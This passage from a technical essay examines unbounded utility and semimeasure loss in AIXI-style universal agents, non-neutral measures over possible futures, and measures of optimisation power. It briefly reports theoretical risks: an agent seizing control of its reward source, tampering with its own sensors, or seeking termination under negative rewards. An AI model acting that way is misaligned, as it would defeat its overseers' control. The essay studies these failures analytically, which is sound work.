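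De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act and perceive repeatedly, with utilities that depend on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. If a program can find, for every number m, a finite run of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least m, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. The utility function itself need not be computable. If utility is unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility is minus infinity or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility is always undefined.

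Experience does not help the agent, because the worlds in de Blanc's proof reproduce everything it has perceived so far and then deliver percepts of enormous utility whatever the agent does. Since these worlds fit the past perfectly, updating on the past can only raise their probability.

Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares policies world by world, so worlds in which the agent's actions make no difference drop out. The comparison can still fail, because some programs deliver the enormous utility only if the agent's next action is to press a certain button, and others deliver it only if the agent doesn't press it. The expected gains and expected losses from pressing rather than not pressing are then both infinite, so the difference in utility has no expectation either.

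### Four exits

De Blanc lists four changes that would avoid the result. The simplest is to bound the utility function. This guarantees that expected utility converges for any prior, but it leads to the timidity described in the previous section.

The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. A reader of the 2007 paper posted an attempted counterexample online that in effect did this. In it, utility equals the output, hypothesis i has probability 3/4^i, and the output under hypothesis i is at most 2^i. Each hypothesis then contributes at most 3/2^i, so the expected utility is at most 3, although the utility function is unbounded. Other readers replied that de Blanc's agent cannot choose its hypotheses. If it considers one function that fits the data, it must also consider every other computable function that agrees with it on the inputs tried so far, however strangely that function behaves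 elsewhere. The first reader accepted this. An agent that used only the hypotheses in the counterexample would have finite expectations, but it would need a reason to rule out all other functions before seeing any evidence against them.

The agent could instead keep every hypothesis at a positive probability but divide that probability by the hypothesis's utility, so that the sum converges. The theorem does not apply to this prior, because the prior has no computable lower bound. Calculating one would require the utility of a program's output without knowing whether the program ever finishes. The agent's beliefs would also depend on its desires, since it would consider a world less likely just because that world would be good.

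A third way to keep expected utility finite is to use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example sets the utility of a percept sequence equal to its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility is unbounded, but he states that every policy has a finite expected utility. That is true of computable policies if program number i has weight 2^−i. For example, the percepts from program number 1,000 have a complexity of about 10 bits plus a constant that depends on the policy, but that program's weight is only 2^−1000.

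The example fails under AIXI's own prior. If a hypothesis of complexity K has weight 2^−K, its complexity is minus the logarithm of its weight, and the average complexity is the *Shannon entropy* of the prior. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves that this entropy is infinite for every universal probability. Some of the hypotheses output a fixed string and then repeat one symbol forever, so the average complexity of the percepts is infinite too. A utility that rises slowly enough with complexity would have a finite expectation even under this prior, but it is hard to see why anyone would want an agent to pursue it.

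The last option is to let utility depend on something other than percepts. De Blanc himself questions defining utility on percepts, because it is like assuming that people care about how they perceive their families and not about the families themselves. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an agent whose utility depends on a model of the environment that it learns from experience. He is mainly worried that an agent with utilities over percepts might tamper with its own sensors. He compares the proposal to his concern for his dogs, whom he can't see or hear but believes are resting happily in the kitchen.

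Defining utility on worlds does not guarantee that the expected utility sum converges. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a set of notes marked as work in progress, describes a program that contains all the agent's past observations. After reproducing them, the program simulates f(m) long, happy human lives, where f is an extremely fast-growing function. If every happy life adds the same utility, the total grows with f(m), while the program's weight falls only in proportion to 1/m. The notes assume that the agent values simulated lives and that repeating an identical life doubles its value, but they suggest that the argument would also work for any other utility function with provably enormous values.

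Hibbard's agent avoids this problem for other reasons. Its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the version with learned models uses only the most probable program as its model. That version therefore doesn't sum over all computable worlds, but it also ignores what the other models predict.

### Probability that goes missing

AIXI maximises reward, which Hutter and others have argued could lead it to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function on histories, partly because people may want to specify an AI's goals themselves. This raises a question about the universal prior that AIXI's reward formula had settled implicitly.

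Some programs output a few percepts and then no more, perhaps because they are stuck in a loop. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the prior has to include them. This makes the agent's beliefs a *semimeasure*, in which the probabilities of a history's continuations can sum to less than the probability of the history itself. Suppose a history has probability 0.4 and only two percepts can follow it. If the two extended histories have probabilities 0.25 and 0.1, the missing 0.05 is the *semimeasure loss*. An agent with utilities over histories has to decide what this missing probability represents.

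A semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no further percept can take no further action. They prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that it can never leave and in which every reward is 0.

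On this interpretation, AIXI becomes more and more confident of its survival. Every new percept eliminates the programs that would have stopped before producing it, so the agent's estimated probability of death on its actual path approaches zero, whatever the true danger. The agent may still expect to die if it does something it has not tried.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of dying. A program can predict the destruction of the agent's hardware by producing blank percepts forever, and then no probability goes missing. Another program may stop when nothing dangerous is happening. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance instead. A program that stops has failed to predict what comes next, and the agent doesn't know how to distribute the missing 0.05 among the possible continuations.

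Under this reading, the agent's beliefs correspond to a whole set of probability measures, one for each way of distributing the missing probability. Wyeth and Hutter calculate expected utility with the *Choquet integral*, which for a non-negative utility function u and a semimeasure ν is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db.

For an ordinary probability measure, the Choquet integral equals the expected utility. For a semimeasure, missing probability counts towards the event "utility is at least b" only if every continuation of the unfinished history has utility at least b. If the continuations in our example have utilities ranging from 3 to 10, the missing 0.05 counts for every b up to 3 and adds 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 to the integral. The Choquet integral is therefore the lowest expected utility that any probability measure in the set gives, so an agent that maximises it optimises for the worst case in that set.

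### A dangerous environment

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment they call "perilous". The agent repeatedly chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Each time it chooses action 2, the history has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t.

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of 1/2^t of receiving its t-th reward, so under the death reading its value is

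2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe policy is therefore better. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives the risky policy a higher value than this, because the environment never gives a reward of 0.

The probability that the history breaks off after exactly t rewards is 1/2^(t+1). The agent has by then collected 2 × (1 − 1/2^t). The worst continuation pays 1 at every later step, which adds 1/2^t, so the total is 2 − 1/2^t. Weighting these totals by their probabilities gives

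Σ (1/2^(t+1)) × (2 − 1/2^t) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3,

where t runs from 0 upwards. The risky policy is now better than the safe one. This makes sense because, if the agent knows only that rewards are 1 or 2, the worst that can follow a failed prediction is a reward of 1 at every step, which the safe policy would have paid anyway.

There are at least two other ways to treat the missing probability. One is the older, "iterative" formula for AIXI's value, which counts the rewards in a history only if the history lasts until the end of the agent's planning period. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) introduced the "recursive" formula that gives 2/3, which is for endless histories and counts rewards as they arrive. The second way is to rescale the probabilities of the next percepts so that they add up to 1, a method due to Ray Solomonoff, who devised the universal prior.

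| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Count only histories that never break off | 1 | 0 |
| Death, keeping the rewards received so far | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescale the remaining probabilities | 1 | 2 |

The environment and the rewards are the same in every row. In this example, the missing probability is the chance that the history ends, so the death reading fits best. In AIXI's prior, the missing probability comes from programs that stop, and it is much less clear which row applies.

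Changing the rewards reveals another difference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that adding a constant to every utility should not affect an agent's preferences. Suppose we subtract 1 from each reward, so that action 1 gives a reward of 0 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. The safe policy is then worth 0. Under the death reading the risky policy is worth 1/3, so the agent now prefers it. Subtracting 1 from each reward takes less from a history that ends early than from one that goes on forever, so if histories that end are outcomes too, we have not subtracted the same amount from every outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are non-negative (and some action has a positive value), but seeks it if all its rewards are negative.

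The ignorance reading doesn't have this problem, because every history under it is infinite and loses the same total. The risky policy's value falls from 4/3 to 1/3 and the safe policy's from 1 to 0, so the ranking stays the same. But the ranking does depend on which rewards the agent thinks possible. If we return to rewards of 1 and 2 and add 0 as a possible reward, the worst continuation gives no reward at all. The risky policy's value then drops to 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe policy, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0.

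Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the loss as ignorance does not by itself justify preparing for the worst. An agent could instead assume the best continuation, and it would then value the risky policy at 2. One argument for some pessimism is that an agent cannot steer events it cannot predict, so it should expect them to turn out worse than those it can control. But that would justify assuming an ordinary outcome, not the worst one. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth describes it as an early conference paper without complete proofs and says that its implications for rationality need further study.

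### What a computer could approximate

The ignorance reading has a technical advantage. Wyeth and Hutter call a quantity *lower semicomputable* if an algorithm can produce rising estimates that converge to it, though we may never know how close they are. The universal prior is lower semicomputable because running more programs for longer reveals more of the percepts they produce, which can only raise our estimate of a history's probability.

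The missing probability lacks this property in general. It is the difference between the probability of a history and the total probability of its continuations, and our estimates of both keep rising. A program that seems to have stopped may produce another percept after a billion steps, which lowers our estimate of the missing probability. An agent that assigns its own utilities to histories that end has to use this quantity directly. Wyeth and Hutter show that with negative rewards, even the ordinary sum of discounted rewards can have a value that is not lower semicomputable.

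The Choquet integral avoids the difficulty. If the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, the value of the best policy is also lower semicomputable. A new percept from a slow program can't lower the estimated value, because it replaces the worst case over many continuations with the worst case over fewer. If rewards are non-negative and include 0, the death reading gives the same values, so it shares this advantage.

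This doesn't make the agent practical. Leike and Hutter had already shown that AIXI is not *limit computable*, which means no algorithm can make a series of guesses about its actions that eventually settle on the right ones. They also showed that a limit-computable agent can come within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve on this.

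### The agent that always waits

Even with a bounded utility function and no uncertainty, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can act or wait at each step. The first time it acts, at step t, it receives an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t, and it never receives any other reward. Acting at step 10 yields 0.9, and at step 100, 0.99. Whatever step the agent chooses, the next one would be better, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

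The utility function in this example is not continuous. Under the prefix distance, two histories are close if they agree for a long time from the start. As n grows, the history in which the agent first acts at step n therefore approaches the one in which it never acts. The utility of first acting at step n approaches 1, but never acting has utility 0.

We can remove the jump by giving endless waiting a utility of 1, but then endless waiting is the best policy. Discounting also removes the jump. If a reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t, acting at step 1 is worth 0, acting at step 2 is worth 1/8, and acting at step 3 is worth 1/12. Acting later is worth still less, so the agent acts at step 2.

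Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous. With finitely many actions and percepts, this guarantees that a best policy exists. To see why, note that some sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the highest possible level. Infinitely many of these policies must agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many agree on how to respond to each possible first percept, and so on. These shared choices define a policy that matches members of the sequence over longer and longer stretches of interaction, so by continuity its expected utility equals that highest level.

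Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if it never presses a button and 0 otherwise. This utility function is discontinuous because pressing the button extremely late is close to never pressing it, but still gets utility 0. Never pressing it is still clearly the best policy, so requiring continuity rules out this simple utility function along with the troublesome ones.

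Continuity also rules out the utilities that caused de Blanc's sums to diverge, as long as there are finitely many actions and percepts. Suppose utility had no upper limit. Then at least one of the finitely many possible first turns would begin histories of arbitrarily high utility, as would at least one continuation of that turn, and so on. These turns form an infinite history that can branch off towards arbitrarily high utility at any point. The infinite history itself has finite utility, so the utility function is discontinuous there. A continuous utility function on these histories is therefore bounded.

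De Blanc's theorem applies only if there are infinitely many possible percepts or the utility function is discontinuous. For example, an agent's utility for a history might be the number of blank percepts before the first signal, or 0 if no signal ever comes. This function is unbounded, is discontinuous at the all-blank history, and has infinite expected utility under every policy.

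## Why there is no neutral measure over possible futures

AIXI's prior and the probabilities Savage derives from an agent's preferences both describe a particular agent's beliefs. People who argue about the long-run future often want a measure that doesn't depend on any particular agent. They claim that good futures are a tiny part of all possible futures, or ask what we would get if we picked a future at random. Neither the claim nor the question has a definite meaning until someone chooses a measure, and that choice can change the answer even for things much simpler than futures.

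### The cube factory

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, describes a factory that makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. He asks how probable it is that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre if we know nothing else about the factory.

The *principle of indifference* gives possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. For a continuous quantity, this means spreading probability evenly over its range. The factory's cubes have at least three such quantities.

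| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Range | Range if the side is at most 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Face area | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, so the principle gives one event three probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that we could use any other power of the side length. Spreading probability evenly over the k-th power gives (1/2)^k, so a suitable k produces any answer between 0 and 1. If we learned that the factory pours a random volume of iron into each mould, we would choose the last row, but we would be relying on evidence about the factory.

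In the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli argued that the planets' orbits could not be aligned by chance. All six known orbits were within 7.5° of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90°, so he gave each a chance of 1/12 and all six together (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. This calculation spreads probability evenly over angles. If we instead spread it evenly over the directions in which an orbit's axis can point, the chance is 1 − cos 7.5°, or about 1/117, for one orbit and about 4 in 10 trillion for all six. The two answers differ by a factor of nearly a million, but both support Bernoulli's conclusion, and an argument that works under every reasonable measure doesn't need a privileged one.

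Sometimes the principle predicts an experiment correctly. Georges Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, asked how often a needle dropped on a floor with parallel lines will cross one. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, spreading probability evenly over positions and angles gives 1/π, or about 0.32, and experiments agree. Spreading it evenly over the sine of the angle instead would have given 1/4. People could find out which answer was right by dropping needles, but van Fraassen denies that they could have found out by reason alone. Nobody can test a measure over futures this way, because nobody can run the future many times.

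### Counting needs a list

If a prize is behind one of three doors, a chance of 1/3 for each door seems reasonable. Counting works here because everyone would list the same three outcomes. In an office with twenty light switches, "all on" is one of about a million configurations, but also one of 21 possible totals of lights on. Treating the outcomes as equally likely therefore gives "all on" a chance of about one in a million if we list configurations, and 1/21 if we list totals.

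The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice in the work of Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to derive probabilities from logic. Three objects each have or lack some property, so there are eight complete descriptions. If all eight are equally probable, learning that the first object has the property leaves the probability that the third has it at 1/2. Carnap preferred to give equal probability to each possible number of objects with the property, and then divide that probability equally among the matching descriptions. The same discovery then raises the probability that the third object has the property to 2/3.

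An agent that gave equal probability to every complete history of yes-or-no events would never learn from experience, so after a million sunrises it would still give the next one a probability of one half.

Physics has the same problem with counting. Suppose two particles can each be in one of two states, and every arrangement is equally likely. If we keep track of which particle is which, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the chance of sharing is 1/2. If we count only how many particles are in each state, as we must for photons, there are three arrangements and the chance is 2/3. If the particles also can't share a state, as with electrons, there is only one arrangement and the chance is 0. No known particle follows the first rule, though it may look the most natural. Physicists could only learn this from experiments.

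### Infinitely many outcomes

No probability distribution can be uniform over a countably infinite set of outcomes. Suppose an outcome is the number of whole years that civilisation lasts, with no upper limit. The probabilities of all the outcomes must add up to 1. If every number had the same positive probability, such as one in a million, the first two million alone would add up to 2. If every number had probability zero, the total would be zero.

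We could drop the rule that probabilities add up over infinite lists, and define the probability of a set as its long-run share of the list. Even numbers would then have probability 1/2. But if we rearranged the list to put two odd numbers before each even one, the share of even numbers would fall to 1/3. The probabilities therefore depend on the order of the list, and whole histories, unlike numbers of years, have no usual order.

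The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. When the list of possibilities is infinite, there is always a flatter distribution than any we name, so the rule needs a further constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no general theory supplies that constraint. If we fix the average time until civilisation ends at 1,000 years, Jaynes's rule gives a 63 per cent chance that it ends within 1,000 years. If we fix the average at a million years, that chance is 0.1 per cent.

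Histories in continuous time are even harder to measure neutrally. The temperature of a room, for example, could follow any of infinitely many continuous trajectories during one day. No useful measure gives sets of these trajectories something like ordinary volume, which stays the same when we move a set without changing its shape.

Under the largest-gap distance between trajectories, a *ball* of radius r contains every trajectory less than r away from its centre. Suppose the day is split into infinitely many shorter and shorter time slots, and let fₙ be the trajectory that is zero except for a spike of height 1/2 in slot n. Any two of these trajectories are 1/2 apart, so the balls of radius 1/4 around them do not overlap. All of these balls lie inside the ball of radius 1 around the zero trajectory. They are shifted copies of one another, so they must all have the same size.

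If each ball of radius 1/4 has positive size, the large ball has infinite size. If each has size zero, so does the whole space, because countably many of them cover it. Their centres can be zigzag trajectories with finitely many corners, all at rational times and heights. The same argument works at every scale, so the measure gives either size zero to everything or infinite size to every ball, however small. We can't use it in either case to calculate what share of the trajectories is good.

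Recording the temperature at finitely many moments avoids the problem, but a small ball's share of a larger one then depends almost entirely on how often we take readings. With 3 readings, exactly 64 balls of radius 1/4 fit into a ball of radius 1 without overlapping. With 100 readings, 4¹⁰⁰ fit, which is more than 10⁶⁰.

Probability measures on trajectories exist, but they are not uniform. A common one is *Brownian motion*, a model of random drift. If we add up the squares of a Brownian trajectory's changes over shorter and shorter steps, the total approaches 1 for standard Brownian motion and 4 if every movement is twice as large. So the set of trajectories with a total of 1 has probability 1 under the first measure and 0 under the second. Two people who both expect random drift but disagree about its size can each be certain of something to which the other assigns probability 0.

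### What symmetry can settle

Jaynes sought to rescue the principle of indifference in another way, by requiring us to assign the same probabilities in any two problems where we have the same knowledge. If we know nothing about the scale of the cubes, for instance, we might give equal weight to every doubling of the side, so that the range from 1/2 to 1 centimetre gets as much weight as the range from 1 to 2. This treats side, area and volume alike, since one doubling of the side is two doublings of the area and three of the volume.

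But there are infinitely many doublings between 0 and 2 centimetres, so the total is infinite and we can't turn it into a probability. To get one, we have to choose a smallest cube. If the smallest cube has a side of 1 millimetre, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 centimetre is 0.77. If it has a side of a tenth of a millimetre, the probability is 0.87.

Symmetry can fix a measure once we know which changes leave our problem the same, but we have to identify those changes by other means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no probability assignment respects every symmetry. Swapping the names of two unexplored planets may leave our knowledge of the future unchanged, but we can't treat a future in which civilisation survives as interchangeable with one in which it ends, because we know a good deal about what might cause each.

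### Volume in phase space

Classical mechanics has a measure with a stronger claim to be privileged. Each point in *phase space* gives the position and momentum of every particle, so it is a world state. In *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009), Jenann Ismael explains that histories are trajectories through this space, and that in a deterministic theory at most one trajectory passes through each point. A set of states at one moment therefore corresponds to a set of histories. By Liouville's theorem, the set's volume stays the same as its states evolve, so we can measure it at any moment.

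Requiring a measure to be conserved over time narrows the choice of measure but does not settle it. For example, a particle moving freely to the right along a track can have any momentum from zero to some maximum. Its possible states form a region on a graph of position against momentum. As time passes, the faster states move further, which slants the region but does not change its area. States with at most half the maximum momentum make up half of that area.

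If we put energy on the second axis instead, the region slants again and its area still does not change. But energy grows as the square of momentum, so the same states now take up only a quarter of the area. The two measures give the first two answers from the cube factory, and both are conserved. In a closed system of interacting particles, we can also multiply the usual volume by any positive function of the total energy and get a conserved measure.

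Physicists have good reason to use the usual volume, which helps them predict how gases behave. But as Ismael observes, probabilities do not appear in the statement of the laws themselves. The volume is also a poor guide to which futures are good. For a large system such as a gas in a box, almost all of the volume at a given energy consists of states in which nothing interesting happens, so good and bad futures would both have negligible volume.

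If we count only the states that match what we know about the present, nearly all of them have a more disordered past as well as a more disordered future, because the laws of classical mechanics work equally well backwards. In those pasts, our memories and records are false. Physicists usually avoid this by assuming that the universe began in a very orderly state, which the volume measure does not imply. The phase space of a field, such as the electromagnetic field, has infinitely many dimensions, so it has no analogue of ordinary volume.

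### The choice of reference machine

AIXI's universal prior doesn't need a volume, because programs are countable. But its weights depend on the *reference machine*, the computer the programs are written for. If one machine can run another's programs after reading c extra bits, its prior gives every world at least 1/2^c of the weight that the other machine's prior does.

The choice of machine often matters little for prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that changing the machine changes the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant. But we can't wait for the errors to stop before deciding what share of futures is good. With a translator of just 20 bits, which is very short for a computer program, the probabilities two machines assign can already differ by a factor of about a million.

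The choice of machine matters even more for an agent that acts. For any computable policy π, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that keeps AIXI following π. They define a world that produces percepts as the original prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this world weight 1/2 and the original prior weight ε/2, for some small ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) to the agent, so it keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Following π never gives the agent evidence against this world, because the world and the original prior predict the same percepts while the agent follows π.

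If ε is 0.001, the machine behind this prior can run the original machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that a machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but this only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of a standard machine. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another. Müller looked for a distribution that stays stable under these simulations, but none exists.

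### The agent's own probabilities

An agent can calculate expected utilities using only its own probabilities, but if it considers a good future unlikely, that is a fact about its beliefs. Another agent with the same evidence but a different prior may disagree without either of them violating the laws of probability.

The agent's probabilities also depend on what it and others are going to do. If a powerful agent is determined to bring about a particular future and knows that it can, it should consider that future nearly certain, however small a part of the possibilities it seemed before. Someone who wants to know how hard a future is to reach must therefore ask how likely it would be if nobody were aiming at it. (Measures of optimisation power need a similar baseline.)

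### Are good futures rare?

In *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is roughly as high a priority as ensuring survival. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the futures in which it survives achieve on average 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible ones. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making every future in which humanity survives as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. If that average were 50 per cent instead of 10, the ratio would be only 4.

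The argument therefore depends on good futures being rare. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what fraction of futures would be "mostly great", given survival. They weight each future by how likely it would be if nobody made serious, coordinated efforts to promote the best outcomes. This measure is a probability distribution, so they don't need a neutral count of futures. They call the distribution "pseudo-objective", meaning that it belongs to an observer who knows much more than we do but still can't predict chaotic processes. But two such observers could start from different priors and may never see enough evidence to agree about a future that happens only once.

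Probability also determines the scale on which Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value. Extinction has value 0, and a best feasible future has value 1. A future is best feasible if it is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of what might happen, and mostly great if its value is above 0.5. Suppose that nearly all futures are equally pleasant but modest, and a few are a hundred times better. If those few together have a probability of 1 in 5,000, the 99.99th percentile falls among them, and a modest future has a value of 0.01. If they have a probability of 1 in 20,000, they lie beyond the 99.99th percentile, so a modest future has a value of 1 and nearly every future is mostly great. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart.

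The scale also includes futures that people reach by deliberately aiming at the best outcomes, while the fraction leaves such efforts out. Leaving them out suits the essay's purpose, which is to find out whether humanity could reach a mostly great future without aiming at one. But a low fraction would not show that humanity is unlikely to reach such a future if it tries.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to illustrate how good futures could be rare. The value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. But as with the cube factory, the result depends on which quantity we spread probability evenly over. If we use the square or the cube of each factor instead, and still treat the 99.99th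 percentile as the best feasible future, the share of mostly great futures changes considerably.

| Quantity with evenly spread probability | Mostly great, one factor | Mostly great, five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor | 50% | 0.6% |
| Its square | 75% | 3.9% |
| Its cube | 87.5% | 11% |

In every row, mostly great futures are much rarer with five factors than with one, so this part of the argument doesn't depend on the choice of scale. However, the scale affects how large their share is. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a moral view makes mostly great futures a narrow target if that share is below 1 per cent, and only the first row falls below this level.

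Other parts of the essay hardly need a measure over futures, because they concern how much value a given future has. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, a flourishing society confined to the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of what a society using all 20 billion reachable galaxies could. On another view, which caps the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, using even one part in 10²² of the resources for bad ends prevents a future from being mostly great. These shares of the resources within one future show that some moral views are demanding, but we still need probabilities to judge how often people would meet the demands.

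The essay's claim that the "vast majority of possible uses of resources" have essentially no value is less careful. It seems to rely on a count, but the essay does not say how to count uses. Almost any way of counting arrangements of matter would probably support the claim, but that tells us little about what people will do. For example, nearly all thousand-letter strings are gibberish, but most of the thousand-letter passages that people print make sense.

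Moorhouse and MacAskill offer better evidence from history. They point out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that many of them did not see these practices as wrong. This evidence can make it more probable that future societies will also overlook serious moral failures, but it has no bearing on how many futures are possible.

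## Measuring optimisation as a share of the outcome space

If we want to credit an agent with bringing about a rare outcome, we have to say how rare that outcome would have been without the agent. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky turns this idea into a score. It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a base measure μ, but no utilities. The *optimisation power* of an outcome x is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the share of the outcome space that is at least as good as x:

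OP(x) = −log₂ [ μ(outcomes at least as good as x) / μ(all outcomes) ].

Suppose there are eight outcomes and μ counts them. If an agent achieves the second best, two of the eight outcomes are at least as good as the one it achieved, so it scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0.

The base measure can also be a default probability distribution, which describes what would happen without the agent. Suppose a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy tomorrow without a tidying robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

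Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. The best of 1,023 random draws lies, on average, in the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution, so a score of 10 bits is about what we would get by trying a thousand outcomes at random and keeping the best.

The preference ordering must be specified independently of the result. Otherwise, any sequence of 30 coin flips could score 30 bits, because we could posit an agent that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that we should only posit a mind with goals if doing so shortens our description of what happens. Stating a preference for one particular sequence takes about 30 bits, so it doesn't shorten the description.

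He also describes the score as how surprised we would be by the result if we believed no optimiser was present, and concludes that highly optimised results are strong evidence of an optimiser. A commenter objects that this repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. If every optimiser we might encounter would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, because to judge whether an optimiser is present, we also need to know how probable the result would be if there were one.

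### What the base measure does

A drone aims for a mark at the centre of a round field with a radius of 100 metres and lands 12.5 metres away. Closer landings are better. If the base measure is uniform over distances from the mark, the share of landings at least this good is 12.5/100 = 1/8, and the drone scores 3 bits. If the measure is uniform over the area of the field, the share is 1/64 and the same landing scores 6 bits.

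Suppose that a drone without guidance would have a 1 in 32 chance of landing at least this close. The score is then 5 bits, whether we record the landing by its distance r or by the squared distance s = r². If f(r) is the default probability density for distance, the density for squared distance is f(√s)/(2√s), and its integral from s = 0 to 156.25 equals the integral of f from r = 0 to 12.5, which is 1/32. A uniform distribution also keeps its probabilities when we convert it this way, but it stops being uniform. As with the cube factory, the answer changes only if we replace the converted distribution with one that is uniform in s.

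A count depends on how we list the outcomes, as it did with the office's light switches. The robot scores 1 bit if we list only "tidy" and "untidy", and 11 bits if we list 2,047 untidy arrangements separately. Adding a million outcomes in which the laws of physics fail overnight would raise its score further, because the robot's outcome would be a smaller share of the list. A default distribution gives those added outcomes a probability of practically zero, so they barely affect the score.

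### Objections to the score

The score uses the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot, which doesn't depend on whether the observer has read the robot's program. This answers the objection that the score depends on what the observer knows, since someone who has read the program would expect a tidy room and so seem to see no optimisation. We could estimate the probability by preparing many similar rooms and leaving the robot out of some.

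This reply removes only part of the dependence. If events are deterministic, an observer who knew everything about the room would assign a probability of either 0 or 1 to it being tidy without the robot, so the robot's score would be infinite or zero. A score of 11 bits therefore reflects either real chance or the observer's ignorance of details, such as whether a visitor was going to tidy up.

A second complaint is that the score ignores how hard the outcome was to reach. If one button brings about the best possible world and another delivers lunch, pressing the first scores far more, though both are equally easy to press. In response to *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, a reader gave a more physical example. Ten heavy rocks must be placed in a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes. One person wants to fill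 the bottom row, another the left column, and a third the top row. Each target is one of about 17 trillion possible arrangements, so each scores 44 bits, but filling the top row takes more lifting.

Wentworth replies that lifting matters because the energy could have been useful elsewhere. If the outcome space includes those other uses, wasting energy lowers the score. A participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* similarly argues that the score already accounts for the use of resources such as memory and computing cycles. For example, an AI that calculates for too long may miss its chance to act. But the score reflects resource use only when it changes the outcome. Two programs that find the same answer before a deadline get the same score, even if one did a million times more work.

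Yudkowsky accepts that effort is a different quantity. He argues that it depends on who is searching, because a problem that is hard for one mind can be trivial for another. He also doesn't equate a high score in one domain with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Separating these concepts is reasonable, but it means a high score alone may reflect wealth or a convenient button.

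The most serious objection is that choosing the default distribution may be the whole problem. Suppose a friend drives us to the airport through ten junctions, with three possible turns at each, and only one route gets us there in time. A driver who turned at random would succeed once in 59,049 trips, so our friend scores about 16 bits. If the default is instead a car with no driver, the car never leaves and the score is infinite. To get 16 bits, we have to remove our friend's knowledge of the route but keep their ability to drive. We must therefore know which part of the situation is the optimiser, and which of its abilities we want to measure, before we can choose the default.

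The default distribution also has to reflect how hard the task is. Getting a glass of water should score higher in a desert than in a kitchen, and it does if we assign it a lower default probability in the desert. But to decide how much lower, we already need to know most of what we wanted to learn from the score. Since no base measure is neutral, a score in bits is useful mainly for comparing results measured against the same stated default.

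### Adding utilities

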